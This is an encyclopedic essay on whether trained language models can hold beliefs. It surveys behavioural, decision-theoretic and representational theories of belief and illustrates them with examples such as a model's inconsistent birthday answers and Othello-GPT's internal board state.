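# Whether and how a trained neural network can be said to hold beliefs

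## What a belief is and what there is inside a trained network

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Engineers, journalists and ordinary users often say that such a model knows the capital of France, wrongly thinks a piece of code is safe, or lied about what it had done. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such statements are ever literally true. They also have no agreed test for which beliefs, if any, a given network holds. The dispute builds on a much older one about what belief is in people and animals, and now also draws on experiments that examine the computations inside trained networks.

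A small example shows the difficulty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The first answer alone fits three descriptions. The model may have been mistaken, falsely believing that Kalai was born on 3 July. It may have been lying, in the thin sense of outputting something it believed to be false. Or it may have had no belief about the date and just produced a string in the right format. The prompt, the output and the facts about Kalai are the same in all three cases, and only the model's beliefs differ. Asking again helps a little, because a settled false belief should have produced 3 July every time. The model gave different dates, which counts against a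 settled false belief but not against one formed afresh in each run.

Researchers who try to detect deception face the same problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that testing such a detector requires examples already labelled honest or deceptive, and that these labels depend on claims about what the model believes.

### Belief and its neighbours

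Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), it refers roughly to the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. A belief need not involve reflection or doubt. For example, most people believe that they have heads. The content of a belief is a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses and can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition.

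The same proposition can be the object of other attitudes, such as hope, fear or doubt. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that both the proposition and the attitude matter for anyone studying a machine. If an engineer finds that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, the system might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And a system that represents a war might be registering that the war has broken out or have the war as a goal.

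That last contrast is between belief and desire. Ana is mistaken if she believes that it is raining and it isn't. If she wants it to rain and it doesn't, she may be disappointed, but she isn't mistaken. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, meaning that beliefs, unlike desires, ought to match the world.

The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief, and most later accounts revise this definition but still require belief. On these accounts, if language models don't believe things, they don't know things either, however many questions they answer correctly.

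Assertion is an act, and what people assert can differ from what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. A liar asserts something he doesn't believe. The difference between assertion and belief is easy to forget with a language model, because most people see little of a model besides its sentences.

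Beliefs also vary in strength. A degree of belief is a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true), and one standard way to interpret the number is through bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed. Philosophers disagree about how degrees of belief relate to plain belief. For example, someone who holds one of ten thousand lottery tickets can be 0.9999 sure of losing and still not regard the question as settled.

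Degrees of belief do help explain what it is to have no view. Having no view about a birthday might amount to a degree of belief of about 0.003 in each of the 365 dates. Someone in that state who was asked for the date three times, and guessed at random each time, would give three different dates about 99% of the time. On this account, being mistaken and having no view lie on one scale, and a model could be anywhere between them.

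Philosophers also distinguish dispositional beliefs, which a person holds in the background, from occurrent beliefs, which the person has in mind at the moment. Chalmers's example of a dispositional belief is that Paris is the capital of France, which he believes even while asleep. A network likewise contains some things all the time and others only during a calculation.

### How a language model works

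A network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed, so every conversation with a given model uses the same weights. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they vary with the input.

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 27.4 billion weights arranged in 62 layers, which are stages of calculation that run one after another. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer passes on 5,376 numbers, called activations, for every token. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) used recordings of the activations entering the first layer and the output of every layer, about 339,000 activations per token.

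Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain the calculation with the words "The cat sat on the". The network first converts each token into a list of numbers that carries information about that token alone. Each layer then updates the lists in two steps. The first, called attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "sat" can reflect that the cat did the sitting. The second, called the feed-forward step, transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, higher for "mat" than for "banana". A program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The context is all the text that the model has received or produced so far in one run.

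These probabilities are probabilities of text, not degrees of belief. After "In the children's story, the moon is made of", a well-trained network should give "cheese" a high probability, but we can't infer from this what it believes the moon is made of. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats a model's degree of belief as a hidden quantity that an observer has to estimate from many different answers and decisions.

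The weights get their values in two main stages. In pretraining, the network receives the start of an existing text and predicts what follows, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. If the text begins "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the adjustment raises the probability of "way". Later training changes the same weights further. In one common method, people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. This takes far less computation than pretraining. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, it took under 2% as much, according to figures in Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026).

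Goldstein and Levinstein note an obvious reason for scepticism here, which is that training directly pushes a model to produce plausible or pleasing text but not to represent the truth. That fairly described the usual training methods in 2024, but it is less accurate for models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers rewarded it for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. Questions about birthdays in casual conversation are not really problems of that kind, though.

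Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages push towards answers like the three wrong dates. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so the network can learn the date only from training text that contains it. From this they derive that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know". But most of the tests developers use to judge their models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

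Context can change a model's output without changing its weights. Türkoğlu describes a small test in which a model answered questions about world leaders using documents from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia. It answered correctly for 70% of the leaders of 2016 and 4% of those of 2018, and swapping the document collection changed its answers without any retraining. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training facts into the weights with supplying them in the context. In one condition, the researchers train a model on twenty facts, one after another, and then ask about them with no reminder in the prompt, so any effect must come through the weights. In the other, they leave the original model unchanged and put the fact in the prompt with the question.

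Context can also make it hard to tell whether a model is mistaken or lying. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it hard to get Gemini to drop the claim afterwards. They take this as a sign that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was honestly mistaken when it said "I am Qwen". Gemini might instead have been following an instruction, as it was trained to do, but Smith and colleagues reply that telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

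### Three words, step by step

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives a simplified account of what happens when a model processes "Michael Jordan plays". The account relies on features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for some property and can be present more or less strongly.

The network starts with three separate lists of numbers, one for each word of "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries the information "Michael" from the first position to the second, where the feed-forward part of a layer combines it with "Jordan" and activates a feature for the person Michael Jordan. Multiplying that feature by certain weights activates others, such as *plays basketball* and *Chicago Bulls player*. Attention then carries these to the last position, "plays", and "basketball" comes out as a probable next token. The link from Jordan to basketball was in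 the weights before the run began, not in the input, and the run brought it into the activations.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that, in real networks, the layers that retrieve a fact about someone overlap in function and need not be adjacent. There is probably no single weight that holds the fact about Jordan.

After the three words, the weights are unchanged. During the run, the software stores some of the activations for every past token in the KV cache, which *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes, and uses them to calculate each new token. The word "basketball" joins the context once it is chosen. The network itself normally retains nothing after the run ends, but *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys systems that save information for later use, and a few that update their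 weights during use.

### Where a belief might be

So we can look for a belief in the weights, the activations or the outputs. Chalmers pairs background beliefs with weights and beliefs now in mind with activations. Beckmann suggests the same pairing but leaves its defence for later work. The pairing fits the Jordan example well, but it fits less well when a user mentions on page one of a long conversation that she is allergic to nuts and asks for a recipe on page forty. In between, that information is in the background, but it is held in the context and the stored activations, not in the weights.

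Activations can also contain intermediate steps that don't appear in the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state where Dallas is located. It found activity representing "Dallas is in Texas" before the model answered "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

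Looking inside the network may even help with the birthday example. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) translated activations into words for prompts about real and invented people. The readout for Nikola Tesla included "alternating", as in alternating current, while the readouts for invented people contained only fragments of their names and some junk. That is roughly what we should expect to find if the network has no view about them. The paper also found that the spread of next-token probabilities alone could not distinguish confident recall from confident invention.

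Anthropic reports a mechanism that could make a model answer confidently when it lacks the information. By default, Claude declines to answer a question for lack of information, but a feature for familiar names suppresses that default. When researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about, plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. Kalai is a published researcher, so his could well be such a name. But neither study examined DeepSeek-V3's answers about the birthday, so this remains only a plausible explanation for them.

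Two questions run through the whole debate. Does a language model have beliefs at all? And if it does, how could anyone find out which? An answer to either takes the form of an ascription, a claim that a particular system has a particular belief. (What counts as the system is a further problem: it might be the network, a single conversation, or a character that the outputs express.)

There are four main views. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its actions when we treat it as roughly rational. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that has that content and plays the right role in reasoning and action. Others deny that language models believe anything, for example because the models' only contact with the world is through text, or because they merely predict the next word. In *Towards formalizing universality*,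 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers all the reasonable procedures for ascribing beliefs to a system, rather than assigning it a single set of beliefs.

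## The view that belief is a pattern in behaviour

People constantly predict each other's behaviour by working out what the other person believes and wants, mostly without noticing. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called this method the intentional stance and based a theory of belief on it. On his theory, something really does have beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour.

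### The intentional stance

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we look at what it is made of and apply the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing works as designed. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if the clock malfunctions.

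The intentional stance is useful when even the design is too complicated to follow. We treat the thing as a rational agent and work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true. A chess player takes this stance when they expect the computer to leave a knight alone because it would lose a rook by taking it.

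Dennett's main rule for the second step is to assume that the system believes every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, we would assume that a man who watched someone load a gun knows it is loaded. False beliefs need a special explanation, which relies mostly on true beliefs. Someone might wrongly believe there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting a yard from the stool.

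We can apply this to DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. If the date was missing from the training text, the model has no belief about it under the rule, and the changing answers fit that. Its desires are harder to identify, because the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. A rational system that had no belief about the date and wanted to follow instructions would have declined to answer. An interpreter has to attribute some other desire to the model, perhaps to answer in whatever format the user asks for, or conclude that it was not fully rational.

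Dennett also warns against treating sentences as an exact record of belief. If a man orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many, any number he gives will be more exact than what he wanted before the question. Beliefs are often imprecise too, and having to put them into words gives them a precision they lacked. The warning applies with some force to language models, since users mostly ask them for words.

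Dennett holds that we can choose whether to take up the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, objected that belief might be only a convenience for observers who can't do the physics. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from the particles alone, so that we might be believers for each other but not for them. Dennett replies that the Martians could calculate the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors and still miss a real pattern, one that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. To see it, they would have to recognise that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

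Engineers working with a language model are in something like the Martians' position, because they have all its weights and can calculate the next-token probabilities for any input. If Dennett is right, this doesn't show that the model lacks beliefs. The engineers must repeat the calculation for each new wording of a question, while someone who ascribes a single belief to the model might predict its answers to thousands of wordings.

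### Goldstein and Lederman's condition

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this approach to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. These beliefs and desires should be coherent and fairly simple. Beckmann and Butlin list accuracy, power and tractability as the criteria for a good interpretation.

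These criteria conflict. If we credit a chatbot with the belief that Paris is the capital of France and a desire to give useful answers, we can roughly predict what it will output when someone asks for the capital, wants help with a crossword or plans a visit to the French parliament. We could instead credit it with a separate desire for each reply it has ever produced. This would match its past behaviour perfectly, but the list would be unmanageable and would not help us predict its answer to the next question.

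Goldstein and Lederman call their view objective interpretationism, and Goldstein explains it by comparison with geology. Tectonic plates exist if the best theory of geology includes them, and it includes them if they help to explain the geological data. If the data of psychology are behaviour, then beliefs exist on the same terms, and nobody would call a tectonic plate a mere manner of speaking. (The system they interpret is roughly a single conversation, since they think the behaviour of a whole model varies too much.)

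Whether existing chatbots meet the condition is an empirical question, and Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence on models' dispositions to act suggestive in places but not decisive. The case for belief looks easier to make for language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with stored memories, plans and goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses one whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Such agents use their goals to decide whether a new observation deserves attention, so someone who knows the goal can predict a good deal about what the agent will notice and do.

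### Schwitzgebel's superficialism

Eric Schwitzgebel reaches a similar view in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* by treating beliefs as we ordinarily treat personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act and react as extraverts do, and it doesn't matter which brain structures produce those dispositions. Likewise, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to call them hideous if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, to think less of a friend's taste on seeing her in a pair, and so on indefinitely. These dispositions hold only other things being equal, since someone who wants to put off a suitor might wear plaid dungarees *because* she finds them hideous.

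His argument for defining belief by dispositions rather than inner architecture is mostly about what the word "believe" is for. Suppose Trina and Jordan share all these dispositions, but Jordan's mind has a quite different inner architecture. We could reserve "belief" for Trina's state and invent another word for Jordan's. But then we would want a third word for what they have in common, and we would use that third word in daily life, especially about people we had just met.

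Unlike Dennett, Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience in the surface pattern that makes up belief. We care about what our friends think and feel as well as what they do. A system that experiences nothing could therefore be at best a borderline believer, and Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree for a long time about which AI systems are conscious. To avoid this problem, he defines a substitute, "belief\*", which requires only the right behaviour and the right transitions between states that are defined by behaviour.

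Roughly, a language model believes\* a proposition if it meets five conditions. It consistently outputs the proposition, or something equivalent, when asked directly. It often does so when the proposition is relevant to another question. It rarely outputs the negation or a statement of ignorance. It tends to draw obvious conclusions from the proposition when they are relevant to its next output. These dispositions stay fairly stable unless it receives new evidence.

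In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one run it answered iron, correctly worked out that the atomic number should be 27, stated that 27 is iron, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. In other runs it was simply right or simply wrong. Schwitzgebel concludes that it probably had no belief\* about this. He was more willing to say that models of that time had a belief\* that Paris is the capital of France, because their answers and inferences about it were very stable. These failures come from an older model, but the same test can be run on any model, one proposition at a time.

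Schwitzgebel thinks people will find it hard not to describe robots as having beliefs. If a nursing robot keeps going to the drawer where the pills were yesterday, and asks whether somebody has moved them, people will naturally explain this by what it believes. He expects them to drop the asterisk because it is awkward to say, until "believes" applies literally to such machines. This is a prediction about how the word will come to be used, and he says explicitly that in our present sense of "belief" a machine without experience would remain an in-between case. So unless language models are conscious, or consciousness turns out not to matter, his argument does not support the full claim that they believe things.

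### From bets to degrees of belief

The beliefs discussed so far have been all or nothing. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, gives a more exact version of the idea that behaviour can determine beliefs.

We worked out the price of the restaurant ticket from a degree of belief, and we can also infer a degree of belief from the prices an agent accepts. Suppose an agent that has read some code can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the code has a bug. It buys at 50, 55 and 60 cents and refuses at 65 and 70. Assume for now that it wants to make as much money as possible on average. If its degree of belief in a bug is *p*, a ticket bought for *c* dollars has an expected profit of *p* − *c*. Buying at 60 cents therefore means that *p* is at least 0.60, and refusing at 65 means that it is at most 0.65.

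We can then check this against the agent's other choices. Its degree of belief that the code has no bug should lie between 0.35 and 0.40, so it should refuse to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if there is no bug. If it buys that ticket as well as the first one at 60 cents, no single value of *p* fits both purchases, and it has spent $1.10 on two tickets that together pay exactly one dollar whether or not there is a bug.

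Leonard Savage, an American statistician, showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) how far this can be taken. His theorem concerns an agent's preferences among acts, where an act settles what the agent gets in each possible state of the world. The preferences have to meet several conditions. The agent must be able to rank all the acts without cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If two acts give the same result when there is no bug, changing that shared result in both must not change which one the agent prefers. It must also be possible to divide the states as finely as we like, for example by adding the results of coin tosses.

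If the preferences meet all the conditions, then there is exactly one probability function *P* over the states, together with a utility function *u* that measures how good each result is for the agent, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. With a finite number of possible results, the expected utility of an act *f* is

EU(*f*) = Σ *P*(*f* gives *x*) × *u*(*x*), summed over the results *x*.

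The function *u* is fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. *P* has the properties that degrees of belief should have, so we can call it the agent's beliefs.

With coin tosses, the agent doesn't have to value money in any particular way. Three tosses of a fair coin have eight equally likely sequences. If the agent would rather win a prize if there is a bug than if the tosses produce one of any four given sequences, its degree of belief in a bug is above 4/8. If it would rather win the same prize on any five sequences than on a bug, its degree of belief is below 5/8. More tosses narrow the range further.

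Savage proved that an agent with coherent enough preferences chooses *as if* it had these degrees of belief and maximised expected utility. The theorem doesn't require the agent to store the numbers anywhere. This is enough for interpretationists, who hold that having the beliefs amounts to choosing in that way. But the theorem's conditions are very demanding, because they cover every possible act, including ones nobody will ever offer.

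### Strange beliefs with strange desires

With enough ingenuity, we can fit almost any behaviour to some combination of beliefs and desires. A chatbot that answers "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France might believe that the capital is Lyon and want to help, or believe that it is Paris and want to mislead. Dennett's own example is the lectern he was speaking from. It stays where it is, so we could describe it as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. If fitting such a description were enough for having beliefs, everything would have them.

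He answers that the description of the lectern gives us no prediction we didn't already have, since we knew it would stand still and chose the beliefs and desires to match. This answer works for lecterns but not for the chatbot, because we don't know what it will say next and both descriptions make definite predictions about it. More questions will help, since a system that wants to mislead should also give wrong answers about Spain, for instance. But a cunning enough liar might tell the truth about Spain to seem reliable, so we can always make the description fit the answers by attributing stranger desires to the system.

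Savage's theorem doesn't remove the difficulty either, because it gives a unique *P* only on the assumption that a result is worth the same to the agent in every state. Suppose the most the agent will pay for the first ticket is 60 cents, and that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to it if there is a bug, perhaps because repairs are expensive. Buying the ticket then gains it 40 cents at double value if there is a bug and loses it 60 cents if there isn't. The agent breaks even when 0.80*p* = 0.60(1 − *p*), so its degree of belief is about 0.43, rather than the 0.60 it would be if a dollar were worth the same either way. Both descriptions fit the same bets, so the bets alone can't show which is right.

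So coherence is too weak a standard. An agent that was certain the moon was made of cheese, and bet accordingly, could satisfy all of Savage's conditions. To rule out strange interpretations, we need a standard for which beliefs are reasonable given the agent's evidence and which desires are reasonable given its situation. Dennett's rules supply one because they require us to attribute the beliefs and desires the system *ought* to have. Preferring simple sets of attitudes also helps, because interpreting the agent as an endlessly cunning liar means attributing ever more complicated plans to it.

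No one fully meets this standard. Dennett starts by assuming that people are perfectly rational, meaning that they believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never contradict themselves, and then weakens this assumption where their behaviour requires it. But when a system fails to draw a conclusion, it can be unclear whether it lacked one of the premises or had them all and reasoned badly. Claude's answer about manganese raises this problem, because it is hard to see which belief about element 27 would best predict an answer containing both iron and cobalt.

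Dennett accepts that in such cases there may be no fact about what the system believes. He also accepts that two rival interpretations could predict someone's behaviour equally well, though he thinks this hardly matters in practice for human beings. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in comparing interpretation to codebreaking, where a longer coded text is less likely to have two unrelated decodings that both make sense. A single conversation with a chatbot is a short text by this measure, but researchers can rerun it many times with different endings, which they cannot do with a person.

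I think desires are harder to attribute to language models than beliefs. For people, Dennett can start from a familiar list of desires that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and he can appeal to evolution to explain why people mostly believe and want what they should. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model. We could start from what its developers trained it to do, but training may not have produced what they intended, and we are often interpreting the model's behaviour to find out whether it did.

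Incoherence alone doesn't distinguish models from people. In *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues report that models' stated probabilities don't consistently follow the rules for updating on evidence. But in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica Hullman (2026) describes someone objecting to a speaker's talk of models' "beliefs", and the speaker replying that people's beliefs aren't clearly consistent either. That seems a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect coherence. It doesn't settle how much incoherence is too much for belief, and interpretationists haven't agreed on a threshold.

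### Thermostats

If belief is a pattern in behaviour, a thermostat would count as having beliefs, because we can reliably predict that it will turn off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. Most people take this as a sign that the theory is flawed.

Dennett accepts that a thermostat has beliefs, but only very minimal ones. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and with different attachments the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. At most it believes that some A is too F. Dennett then imagines giving it eyes to spot shivering occupants, the ability to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the means to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition gives its internal states a larger role in its behaviour and makes it harder to imagine the device controlling anything except the heating. Eventually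 it is natural to describe it as having beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett sees no single point between the thermostat and us at which real belief begins.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, likewise accept that very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is true, but add that this implies nothing about consciousness or intelligence. I think this reply adequately defends the theory, but it makes the conclusion that a language model has beliefs less exciting than it sounds. We would still want to know how rich and specific those beliefs are. A chatbot is hard to place on Dennett's measure because it has an enormous number of connections among its internal states but often only one channel, text, between those states and the world.

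### A machine that looks up every reply

The American philosopher Ned Block described a harder case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers list every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour, and store the list in a machine. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and sends back the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. For an hour it converses as well as any human being. Yet it only searches a list, and Block concluded that it had the intelligence of a toaster. It seems equally clear that it doesn't believe what it sends back.

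One response is that nobody could build a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation. Suppose a person has only a thousand sensible remarks to choose from at each turn. Ten turns give 10<sup>30</sup> sequences of remarks, each of which needs its own reply, and 27 turns give 10<sup>81</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anything that converses well and fits in a finite space must therefore work in some more efficient way. Dennett similarly thinks that brains must use compact and endlessly extensible principles of representation to cope with so many possibilities. Good behaviour over a wide enough range is therefore strong evidence about how a system works internally.

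The same arithmetic shows that a language model can't be Block's machine. If each of four turns can be any of a thousand remarks, there are a trillion possible sequences, about 36 for every weight in Gemma 3 27B. The model could still have memorised the replies to common questions, so a correct answer to one of those is weak evidence of anything more than memorisation.

Block's argument works even if the machine could never be built. If the machine he describes would believe nothing, then behaving like a believer is not the same as being one. An interpretationist can reply that the machine does have beliefs. Schwitzgebel notes that on purely behavioural views even a solid block of balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow always acted like a believer. His own view doesn't commit him to granting the machine beliefs, since it presumably has no experiences and so matches only part of the pattern.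 That won't satisfy those who think the problem has nothing to do with experience. They object that the machine never works anything out. Its reply about Paris and its reply about France are separate entries in a list, and neither depends on any common piece of information inside the machine.

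## The view that belief is an internal representation with the right role

Unlike Block's machine, a person who believes that Paris is the capital of France has an internal state that leads her to answer a quiz question correctly, book the right train and spot the mistake in a friend's essay. Representationalists say that this state is the belief. To count as one, it must, roughly, combine with other beliefs in reasoning and with desires in producing action. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Schwitzgebel's estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of this view.

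The birthday example would then have a definite answer, at least in principle. If DeepSeek-V3 was mistaken when it output 3 July, it contained a state that played the role of a belief and had the content that Kalai was born on 3 July. If it was lying, it contained a state with the same role but the content that he wasn't born on that date. If it had no view, it contained neither state. To check, we would need to know what gives a state in a network its content and which role makes it a belief.

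### Fodor's inner sentences

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave representationalism its best-known form. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he proposed that people think in an inner language whose sentences are physical states of the brain. On this view, to believe that it is raining is to have an inner sentence with that meaning stored among one's beliefs, and to want it to rain is to have the same sentence stored among one's desires.

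Because inner sentences have parts that can be rearranged, anyone who can think that Ann loves Ben can also think that Ben loves Ann. Reasoning can also be mechanical. If someone's beliefs include the sentences "if it is raining, the match is off" and "it is raining", a process that only matches the shapes of sentences can add "the match is off" to those beliefs.

Fodor later gave three conditions for a theory to be about beliefs and desires. The states it describes must be able to be true or false, or satisfied or not. They must cause things. And what common sense says about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them. Common sense says, for example, that people who want to stay dry and believe it is raining tend to take an umbrella.

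It is unclear whether a network's activations have parts that recombine as words do. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model handles "A is B" but fails with "B is A". This failure would be odd in a system that stored inner sentences and could rearrange them. But representationalists needn't accept Fodor's inner language, since a map also has content and isn't made of sentences.

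### What could make a state about a disc on a board

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. When a player places a disc in Othello, any opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs change colour. For example, the square E5 starts with a white disc, which turns black if Black opens on F5. The text records this move only as "F5" and doesn't mention the change on E5.

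Othello-GPT almost always continued a game with a legal move, and a probe could read the colour of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. The model wasn't looking up stored games. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that when Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the possible games from the training data, the model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time in tests that included those games.

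Let the "E5 state" be the pattern of activations that accompanies a black disc on E5. Philosophers have four main accounts of what could make such a state *about* E5.

Informational accounts start from the fact that some things are signs of others, as smoke is of fire. A standard measure is mutual information:

I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*)

Here H(*X*) is our uncertainty about *X*, and H(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty left once we know *Y*. Suppose the disc on E5 is black in half of all positions, so our uncertainty about it is one bit, as with a coin toss. If readings of the network are wrong 1.7% of the time whatever the true colour, about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain after a reading. So the activations carry at least 0.88 bits about the disc. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that if representation only requires carrying information, nothing special stops language models from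 representing the world.

Beliefs can be false, which is hard to explain in terms of information. The American philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that *p* only if *p* is certain given the state. On that definition, a state can't carry the information that E5 is black when E5 is white. Dretske therefore proposed that a state's content depends on the information it carried by the end of a learning period, so that later occurrences of the state could be wrong.

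Causal accounts say that a state is about whatever causes it in the right way. Cats cause our experiences of cats, but only text causes a text-only model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, so there is still a causal chain from cats to activations. They add that some representations share a cause with what they represent. For example, falling air pressure causes both a barometer's low reading and the storm that follows.

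The E5 state fits the barometer pattern well. Putting a disc on F5 leads both to a black disc on E5 and to the "F5" in the record that the model later receives. But it is hard to say why the state should be about the disc rather than the letters. Fodor's test doesn't help much. A painted mule can make us think "zebra", but only because zebras do, so the thought is about zebras. The text "F5" would produce the E5 state even if a computer had generated every game and no physical board had ever existed.

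Fodor also required that the state itself have effects. Goldstein and Levinstein think Othello-GPT meets this condition, because changing the model's internal state changed its predicted moves to fit the board the new state represented.

Structural accounts compare representations to maps. On these accounts, a state has its content because it belongs to a system of states whose relations mirror the relations among the things represented. The states for E5, F5 and the other squares would therefore have to be related to one another roughly as the squares are on the board. Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence for such mirroring comes mainly from colours. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, sixty examples of colour names paired with numerical codes from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. According to Yetman, the right name was among the model's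 three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had shuffled the pairs at random. The researchers also rotated the whole colour space, which made every pair new but kept the distances between colours. The model then scored 36%, so it had probably not just memorised the codes.

Structure alone can't settle what a state is about. If we rotate an Othello board by 180 degrees, the starting position looks the same and every rule still holds, but E5 is now where D4 was. A system of states that mirrors the board therefore mirrors the rotated board equally well, and nothing in the structure makes the E5 state about E5 rather than D4. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives a more extreme case: distances between points in a frog's brain activity happen to match distances between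 asteroids in another galaxy. The match plays no part in how the frog catches food, so Williams requires that a system's success at some task depend on the correspondence.

Teleosemantic accounts derive a representation's content from its function, and its function from its history. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and the habit survived because those things were mostly flies, so a frog that swallows something else has made a mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a similar kind of selection, because weights that reduce prediction error persist. Training adjustments aren't random as mutations are, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this doesn't matter, since both processes give a clear sense of what counts as success or failure. On this account, the weights that produce the E5 state persisted because the state usually matched the colour of the disc, which helped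 to predict legal moves. The state's function is therefore to match that colour, and it is wrong when it doesn't.

But perhaps training selected the state only for predicting text. In Othello, this is hard to distinguish from selection for tracking the game, because illegal moves don't appear in the records. Williams separates the two with a case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. Pretraining would still reward "Warsaw" as the best prediction of what people will write, even though it is the wrong answer to a question about the capital. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that keeping track of the world can be a means to predicting text. For example, understanding physics helps a model predict a physics textbook. That seems right for most of what a model learns, since what people write usually depends on how things are. The case is stronger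 for models whose developers also reward correct answers to checkable problems.

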